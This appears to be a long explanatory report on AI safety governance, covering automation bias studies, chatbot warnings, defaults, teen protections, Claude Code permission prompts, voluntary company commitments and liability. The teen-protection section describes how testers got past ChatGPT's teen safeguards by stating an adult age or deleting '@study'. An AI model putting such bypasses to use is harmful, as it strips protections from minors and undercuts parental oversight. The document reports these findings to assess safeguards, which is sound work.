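A common objection to resigning is that the company will hire someone less careful. Suppose a careful engineer has a one-in-five chance of getting any given hazard fixed, and the replacement has one in ten. Resigning then halves the chance that the person in that job gets a hazard fixed, unless leaving itself achieves something. If several careful people leave, the remaining staff will also find it harder to object, because they will have fewer allies.

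Sometimes nobody takes over the work when an objector leaves. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had been losing out to new products. OpenAI disbanded his team, and Leike took his expertise to Anthropic, a competitor.

But leaving can put pressure on a company that depends on scarce experts. *Unsafe at any AUC* notes that leading AI developers can choose among employers, and that some move because they think a firm is or isn't serious about safety. Resigning can also free people to speak, as it did for the twelve who filed the court brief. And the objection that somebody else would do the work anyway, if applied without limit, would excuse the Volkswagen engineers for writing the cheating software.

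How much influence is lost when someone resigns depends largely on whether it belongs to the person or the post. If Kelsey had resigned, the next reviewer would have had the same legal power to find the application incomplete, and the chemist could still have delayed it. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had to win over coworkers one at a time, so most of such a worker's influence is lost when they leave.

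### Giving critics real power

*Unsafe at any AUC* finds the same organisational faults in many disasters, including constant time pressure, hostility to bad news and rewards for growth rather than safety. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, the risk department ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

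One remedy is to give some people the job of looking for ways a project could fail, but this can easily become a formality. In experiments, appointed devil's advocates have had limited effect when colleagues knew they were only playing a role. *Unsafe at any AUC* therefore argues that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and a "real capacity to affect decisions".

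The space shuttle Challenger disaster shows why protection alone is not enough. A few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in cold weather would be dangerous, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. The engineers had to convince managers that the launch was unsafe, whereas in Kelsey's case the burden was on Merrell to show her that its drug was safe.

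Many organisations rush their work and dislike bad news without causing a catastrophe, so studying disasters can't show how much each fault raises the risk. The parallels with AI companies are also mostly illustrative, not measured. But the faults closely resemble what AI ethics workers describe, especially the workers' own lack of authority to delay a launch.

Many technology companies already give some of that authority to the engineers who keep their online services running. These engineers agree with managers in advance how much disruption is acceptable, and if a service exceeds the limit, the company delays new features. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but they have to justify doing so afterwards. An engineer who wants a delay can therefore point to a limit that managers have already accepted, instead of having to win the argument before every launch.

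An AI company could set similar limits for dangerous test results. Such limits work for online services largely because a company loses money and customers when its service goes down. An AI company may lose very little when its chatbot harms a few vulnerable users, in which case its executives have much less reason to set a strict limit or respect it. *Unsafe at any AUC* concludes that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

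## Can users protect themselves, and what do default settings change?

Users face the hazards that a company's engineers miss or can't fix. To avoid harm, users have to know what the system is bad at, check its output, reject bad advice even when it sounds convincing, and decide what the system may do without asking them.

It is hard for users to protect themselves from AI errors. AI companies publish scores on standard tests, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that 85% accuracy on such a test means little to an everyday user. Checking answers takes up the time that people hoped to save by using AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people answered quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a chatbot that researchers had set up to give plausible false information. The people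 who relied on it most tended to copy whole paragraphs and start without properly reading the task, and they sometimes hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, it leads to two types of error. People may follow wrong advice despite having contradictory information, or fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them.

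*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the first type. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
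|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The AI product was imaginary, and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong, so the experiment can't show how often radiologists make such mistakes with a real product.

Doctors make similar mistakes with chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored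 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The 12-point gap was probably wider on the three cases with errors, since the other three suggestions had none.

People without specialist knowledge seem at least as trusting. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 participants reasoning puzzles and let them consult an AI system. Participants accepted the system's faulty reasoning 73% of the time and overruled it 20%, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

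AI help can still make people more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who check the paperwork when a creditor is about to win a case because the debtor never responded. Reviewers correctly judged whether the creditor had sued before the deadline 87% of the time with AI help and 78% without it. But when the AI was wrong, reviewers with AI help did slightly worse than those without it. Good advice can therefore reduce the total number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch.

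Organisations can make this kind of review more reliable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's, give a reason whether they agree or disagree, and have a workload that leaves time to think. It also recommends auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with the machine. Most of these measures require an employer to reorganise the work. A person using a chatbot at home could form their own judgement first, but would have to remember to do it every time.

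### Do warnings work?

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) report a randomised trial of the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". They asked 186 medical students to diagnose three ambiguous cases. Each student then read an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT, and could switch. The students switched 15.9% of the time when they saw the warning and 15.3% when they didn't.

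The title slightly overstates that result. The students gave the advice only about half the weight usual in such experiments, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so the trial didn't test whether a warning helps people catch a clear error.

Another warning worked much better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. Their views shifted about half as much as those of participants who saw no warning, a difference of only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Their general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

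This warning may have worked better because it gave people a specific reason for suspicion. But participants saw it just before a single conversation, whereas the line under a chat window is there for every reply, so people probably stop noticing it. Someone who sets up a chatbot to mislead voters is also unlikely to display a warning.

Even well-meaning companies may drop warnings. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) compares how chatbots released in different years answered medical questions. In 2022, 26% of answers included a medical disclaimer, but by 2025 fewer than 1% did. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, so the true decline across the industry is uncertain. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that one motive for dropping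 disclaimers is to make people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more.

### Does AI literacy training work?

Training can change what people say they would do. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions, in a trial that analysed 592 Australian adults without a university education. On a five-point scale, intention to ask ChatGPT in higher-risk situations averaged 3.1 without the lesson, 2.7 with the images and 2.4 with the animation. Intentions for lower-risk situations didn't change, so the lesson seems to have taught people to tell the two apart rather than to avoid ChatGPT altogether.

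In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model being trained, then rated their own AI literacy higher than a comparison group rated theirs. But people may feel they understand AI better without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

The trial with the 44 doctors is more informative in that it measured performance. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, but they still showed a lot of automation bias after 20 hours of training.

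### Training staff to recognise phishing

Research on phishing has followed people through months of ordinary work, which no AI study of this kind has done. Phishing emails trick readers into clicking harmful links or revealing passwords, and employers have spent years training staff to recognise them.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months, each employee received one fake phishing email a month. The researchers had randomly divided staff into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link saw one of four types of training, which ranged from a page of tips to an interactive exercise about the email they had just fallen for. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message. This is how some of the ten emails performed:

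| Subject of the email | Clicked, untrained group | Clicked, trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all ten emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often, a difference larger than chance would explain but tiny compared with the difference in click rates between clumsy and clever emails. The hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

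One reason is that few people absorbed the training. Only those who clicked saw any, about half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The problem was also widespread, since 56% of employees clicked at least once during the eight months. A single click can be enough for an attacker. Suppose an email fools 10% of untrained staff and 8.3% of trained staff. If the attacker sends it to 100 people in either group, the chance that somebody clicks is over 99.9%.

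Earlier results were worse. In a company studied in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), employees who were offered training after clicking later clicked more often than those who weren't. The researchers couldn't tell why. Some employees may have thought the training page meant the company had protected them from a real attack, or trusted its defences too much in general. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), had more favourable results. But as Ho and colleagues note, its training worked no better than an email warning staff about the consequences of failing again, so the benefit may have come from the reminder rather than the lesson.

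Phishing is an imperfect parallel for AI. Criminals design phishing emails to deceive and send them when the reader is busy with something else, whereas people choose when to ask a chatbot a question. But phishing emails often contain clues, such as an odd sender address, while a chatbot's false sentences usually look just like its true ones. Still, the comparison suggests treating short trials with attentive volunteers as a best case. In one laboratory study of phishing that Ho and colleagues cite, volunteers spent 15 minutes on their training.

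### Why defaults work

If people put little effort into protecting themselves, much depends on their default settings. Researchers give three main reasons why people keep a default. Changing it takes effort, people may read it as advice, and they may see it as what they already have, so changing it feels like giving something up.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults shifted choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. By a rough conversion, that is enough for 63% of people to choose an option when it is preselected, compared with 37% when the alternative is preselected.

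Effects varied widely around the average. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that the default made people less likely to choose that option. Defaults tended to have the strongest effect when people saw them as advice or as the status quo, and tended to have less effect on environmental decisions than on consumer ones. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) mentions more recent policy research in which making donation the default did not increase donations.

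### How strong are nudges in general?

Defaults are one type of nudge, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges of all types and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Nudges that changed how a choice was set up, such as defaults, had larger effects than nudges that gave people information.

But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies can overstate it. Small studies make this worse, because they reach statistical significance only when they happen to find a large effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many studies with little or no effect are missing. The average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. They found evidence against an average effect for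 nudges that give information, but the evidence was inconclusive for the group that includes defaults.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the complete records of two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. The records covered 126 randomised trials and 23 million people. In these trials, nudges increased the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a separate set of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

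Defaults can still work. The government teams mostly tested letters, emails and other messages, and an average near zero can combine many weak nudges with a few strong ones. The Swiss households that kept their green electricity tariff for years were in a large trial of a real default. Still, the figure of 0.68 is probably too high, and the effect of any new default on what people do needs to be measured.

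### Protections for teenagers

Teenagers cannot change some of the defaults OpenAI chose for ChatGPT for Teens, such as "Reduce sensitive content", which is on from the start. The success of this setting therefore depends less on teenagers' choices than on whether OpenAI applies it to the right users and whether it works.

For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after the launch. Some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. But the chatbot failed to refer teenagers to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the testers told the chatbot that they were 13.

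The parents' alerts also failed to arrive when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI replied that linking can take hours to take effect and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media said that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Either way, a parent who links accounts during a crisis could wrongly believe that the alerts are already working.

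OpenAI reports that in nearly half of teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without the same figure for similar conversations that had no reminder, we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway.

OpenAI's parental controls are off by default until a parent and teenager link their accounts. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many families do this, but there are figures for similar controls on social media. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today. Snapchat's chief executive reported that parents had linked to 400,000 of its roughly 60 million daily users under 18, or less than 1%, according to The Hill. These figures make the earlier illustration, in which about a third of families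 completed every step, look far too optimistic.

A determined teenager can get around some of the protections. One who gives an adult's age starts with the adult version. Parents can set "Study Hours", during which the chatbot gives hints instead of answers, but the testers could turn this off by deleting the word "@study" from the message box. The most popular chatbots also require users to be at least 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion.

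### Permission prompts for AI agents

A cautious default can still rely on users to be vigilant. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can change files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for approval before each of these actions. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic warned of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users who tired of the prompts could turn them all off with a single option, whose name includes the words "dangerously skip permissions".

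Most people stopped checking even without that option. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that they aren't checking, because most commands are probably safe. But Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands, and the software blog Hyrax gives the results. People blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 14%, while an automated checker blocked 937, or 89%. The share people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

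In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscribers, so that software now decides which actions to allow. Enterprise customers still have to turn this on themselves. On these figures, the old default looked like a structural measure because it applied to everyone, but it was an individual-focused one because it protected only those who read each prompt. If the human and automated checks failed independently, keeping both would reduce the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11% to about 9.5%.

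The new default also has risks. Anthropic ran the test and has a commercial interest in the result, since customers get more work done when the agent doesn't stop to ask. An 11% failure rate is high if a single command can delete a company's records. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts a task, so they are capable of some supervision. They seem to pay much more attention to one important decision than to fifty small ones, so a better default might save their attention for the decisions that matter most.

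### Who benefits from the default?

Companies and users may have the same interests when it comes to permission prompts, but their interests often differ over personal data. In teenagers' ChatGPT accounts, the setting that lets OpenAI train its models on their conversations is on by default, according to 24matins' *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI chose this default and benefits from the data. Parents who object have to link their account to their teenager's, find the setting and turn it off.

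Anthropic made a similar choice for adults in 2025, when it asked people with personal accounts whether it could train on their chats and set the switch to "on" by default. Neither company seems to have published how many people change the setting. If defaults are as strong as the research suggests, the share who leave it on is a poor measure of how many would switch it on themselves.

The main weakness of relying on companies to choose good defaults is that defaults serving the company work just as well as protective ones, mainly because people seldom change either kind.

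### A default fixed by law

Manufacturers used to ship many internet-connected cameras and routers with the same factory password, such as "admin", and many buyers never changed it. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of these devices by trying about 60 common username and password combinations. Its operators used the devices to flood other computers with traffic, and one attack made Twitter, Netflix and other major sites hard to reach for much of a day.

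Advice to buyers was unlikely to solve this. Someone whose camera was hijacked might never notice, because the camera kept working and the damage was done to other people. Manufacturers also had little reason to act, since a separate password for each device costs money and few customers ask for one.

Since April 2024, the United Kingdom has banned universal default passwords on most internet-connected consumer devices. Each device must have its own password or make the buyer set one, and manufacturers can't use passwords that count upwards from one device to the next. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

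The ban doesn't cover devices that people already own, and a buyer who has to set a password can still choose a bad one. But it requires nothing of the buyer who would never have thought about passwords, and a manufacturer can't quietly reverse it when it becomes inconvenient.

The password rule is also easy to check, because an inspector can buy two identical cameras and compare their passwords. Some AI defaults would be almost as simple to regulate. A law could require companies to keep training on children's chats off by default, and an inspector could verify the setting by opening a new account. It is much harder to write a rule that makes a chatbot respond carefully enough to a teenager in despair, because its responses can vary across thousands of possible conversations and change with every new model.

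## Do AI companies keep safety promises that nobody can enforce?

A company that protects its users by choice is much like a shopper trying to eat less salt. It has to keep noticing the danger, making the effort and bearing the cost while others take the cheaper option. Its precautions, like OpenAI's teen default, also protect mainly its own customers.

In one respect, a careful company can achieve less than a careful engineer. An engineer who persuades managers to hold back a dangerous model protects everyone who would have used it. An AI company can delay its own model but not a competitor's, and customers who don't want to wait can switch to the competitor's.

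### A game with two companies

Imagine that companies A and B share a market worth $1,000 million a year. Each can test its next model thoroughly, which costs $100 million, or cut the testing short at no cost. The figures are invented, and they rest on three assumptions:

- If both companies make the same choice, each gets half the market.
- If only one cuts testing, it launches first and takes $700 million of the market, leaving $300 million for the other.
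- Each company that cuts testing makes a serious accident more likely. An accident would turn customers against the whole industry, so the added risk costs both companies $150 million on average.

Their yearly profits, in millions of dollars, are then:

| | B tests thoroughly | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | A 400, B 400 | A 50, B 550 |
| **A cuts testing** | A 550, B 50 | A 200, B 200 |

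Both companies would rather earn $400 million than $200 million, so both would prefer that everyone tests. But A earns $150 million more if it cuts testing, whatever B does: its profit rises from $400 million to $550 million if B tests, and from $50 million to $200 million if B cuts. B faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies cut testing and each earns $200 million.

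A public promise changes what a company does only if breaking it would cost the company more than it gains. If a company would gain $150 million by cutting the safety work it promised, and the bad publicity would cost it $60 million, it would still come out $90 million ahead.

A fine of $200 million would be enough to make both companies test. A company that cut testing would earn $350 million rather than $400 million if its competitor tested, and nothing rather than $50 million if its competitor also cut. With both testing, neither would pay the fine, and each would earn twice as much as it did without the rule. But if inspectors caught only half of all violations, the average fine would be $100 million and cutting would pay again. The fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed the $150 million a company gains by cutting. A licence works more directly, because a company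 that hasn't done the tests can't release the model.

The table leaves out harm to the public, so even the level of testing that suits both companies may be too low for everyone else. The table also shows only one choice, but AI companies release models repeatedly. Suppose B would respond to any cut in A's testing by permanently cutting its own. A would then gain 150 once and lose 200 in every later year, which would leave it worse off unless it values next year's profit at less than about 43% of this year's.

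Companies can therefore stay careful without a law, but only if each can see what the other is doing and expects the competition to continue. A company that thinks the next model will decide the race has little future profit to lose by being careless.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight safety commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting what models can and can't do, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them.

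In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

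The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%. For protecting model weights the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Scores on single indicators varied even more:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
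| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their safety teams enough resources or authority, which ethics workers in the industry say they lack.

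These scores measure disclosure, so they can miss work that companies did in private. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish anything, and a detailed account of how they protect their model weights could help someone steal them. Some commitments were also a poor fit for several of the companies, which mostly don't build models.

In other ways the scoring was generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, many because their models produced neither. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

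It is also unclear whether the promises changed what the companies did. The first seven to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the early signers may already have been more careful. The lack of public evidence matters even if the private work was excellent, because in the game A has reason to keep testing only if it can see that B is testing too.

### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, provides more recent evidence. The institute collected public documents, test results and questionnaire responses on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and organised them into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

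| Company | Overall result | One change the institute recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highest grade | Restore its commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | Top three | Stop leaders from overriding its safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | Top three | Make clear who can halt a release |
| Meta | Fourth | Protect whistleblowers better |
| Z.ai | Pass, below Meta | Publish a full safety framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | Pass, below Meta | Publish a full safety framework |
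| xAI | Fail | Build a substantial safety team |
| DeepSeek | Fail | Publish a full safety framework |
| Mistral | Fail, lowest grade | Publish a full safety framework |

No company scored above a C− in the index for its plans to keep very powerful AI from threatening humanity. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

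The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary promises fail. It chose the index's indicators and experts, and at least one of those experts runs a group that also campaigns for regulation. Mistral also objects to the method, and told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights and let customers add their own safeguards (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

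The grades depend on the experts' judgement, but anyone can check the finding about pauses by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. Anthropic's case is the best documented because the company explained its decision at length.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

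The policy seems to have influenced the company's work. When Anthropic (2026) announced the later change, it said the policy had pushed it to build better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on a stricter set of protections in May 2025.

But Anthropic also decided for itself what the policy required. In the same month, it narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question didn't require protection against it. In October 2024, it had reported a few of its own lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and said the longer interval would prevent rushed testing.

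On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unilateral promise to pause. It gave four main reasons:

1. The risk depends on every company. If one paused while others carried on, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.
2. The danger levels were harder to recognise than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end.
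3. Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
4. One company might be unable to provide the strongest protections. Anthropic cites a RAND report which concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive put the first reason more bluntly, saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

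Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors have strong protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor, which is the case in the game where B cuts testing and A would earn only 50 by staying careful. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

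Anthropic's first reason closely matches the logic of the game, but even in the game, when B cuts testing, A can halve the added risk of an accident by testing its own model. Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe also depends on the assumption that its presence among the leading companies makes the others more careful. That may be true, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason to believe it, because it wants to keep selling its models.

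The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* warns that when one company loosens its commitments, AI development speeds up, which gives every company more reason to loosen its own.

People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one company paused while others moved ahead, had not yet arisen. By that account, it withdrew the promise before having to act on it. The difference matters little to the public, because a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives little protection when it is needed.

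### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), co-written by the head of the centre, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November.

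*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the centre's three charges against Anthropic: that it warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. A month earlier, AI safety advocates had complained that a leaked bill Anthropic drafted would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the bill.

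Anthropic's own documents confirm the second charge, but the signers' complaint that it "quietly" weakened its pledges is only partly fair. The company published the new policy with a long explanation, although it didn't say outright in the announcement that it had dropped the promise to pause.

The signers also single out Anthropic for something that four companies did, because they say only Anthropic uses a reputation for safety to its advantage. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed four months after his institute gave Anthropic its highest grade. The two judgements are compatible, because the industry is dangerous and even its safest company may be unsafe.

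The signatures aren't evidence that the signers want the pledge restored. Some signers want to stop the development of more powerful AI, while others, such as Guillaume Verdon, want companies to build it as fast as possible. A few run AI companies.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. So a company can pause without having promised to, even to its own disadvantage. But Anthropic can end this pause whenever it likes, and withholding a model from the public doesn't stop a company from building a stronger one. In an essay published that day, Anthropic's chief executive described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for binding rules on the whole industry.

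### What voluntary commitments can achieve

One advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. The first seven companies made their promises to the White House in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. California's law on the most advanced models took effect two and a half years later. Although nobody was enforcing them, the promises also outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded.

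Companies can also test methods before lawmakers require them. Anthropic found that danger levels set in advance were too ambiguous to apply with confidence. If a law had copied those levels in 2023, regulators would have faced the same problem, and laws usually take longer to change than company policies.

Competition can also favour care. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract better staff and competitors copy them to keep up. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In the game, if thorough testing brought A more than $150 million worth of extra talent and customers, A would test even without a rule requiring it. Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he gives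 no figures.

There is better evidence that companies copy one another's policies. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the rules under the EU's AI Act now require companies to have safety frameworks, and Anthropic and GovAI say that the voluntary policies helped shape these requirements.

These laws mainly adopted the duty to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A duty to pause would cost a company far more. Voluntary commitments may therefore work well for developing rules that companies can accept, but not for securing the rules they most want to avoid.

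Unenforceable promises can also give politicians a reason not to legislate. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that this works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties, and its signers must still compete with companies that have not made this promise, such as DeepSeek and Mistral.

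Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were taking responsibility. If other officials share Sacks's view, the accord could delay binding rules even if every company keeps to it.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define exactly what counts as keeping them, be tailored to each company, and let the public check whether companies keep them. The accord's outside audits go further than the 2023 commitments, but the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. England's Responsibility Deal on salt had a similar weakness because companies did much of their own monitoring.

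## When does legal liability make companies careful enough?

An AI company can't withdraw an injured person's legal claim the way it can withdraw a promise to the public. Liability lets a company decide how to prevent harm and makes it pay if it fails. In theory this should make companies careful enough, but the theory fails when a company can't afford to pay for the harm or when nobody sues.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

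Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused a real injury by doing so. Taking a risk isn't enough, so a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a fine but has no one to compensate.

In 1932 an American court found that the owner of a tugboat without a working radio had not taken reasonable care, even though many tugs had no radio. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost because the tug didn't have one. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that decision, turned the comparison into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Under the formula, a company is negligent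 if it leaves out a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of the accident it would prevent (P) multiplied by the loss from that accident (L), or B < P × L.

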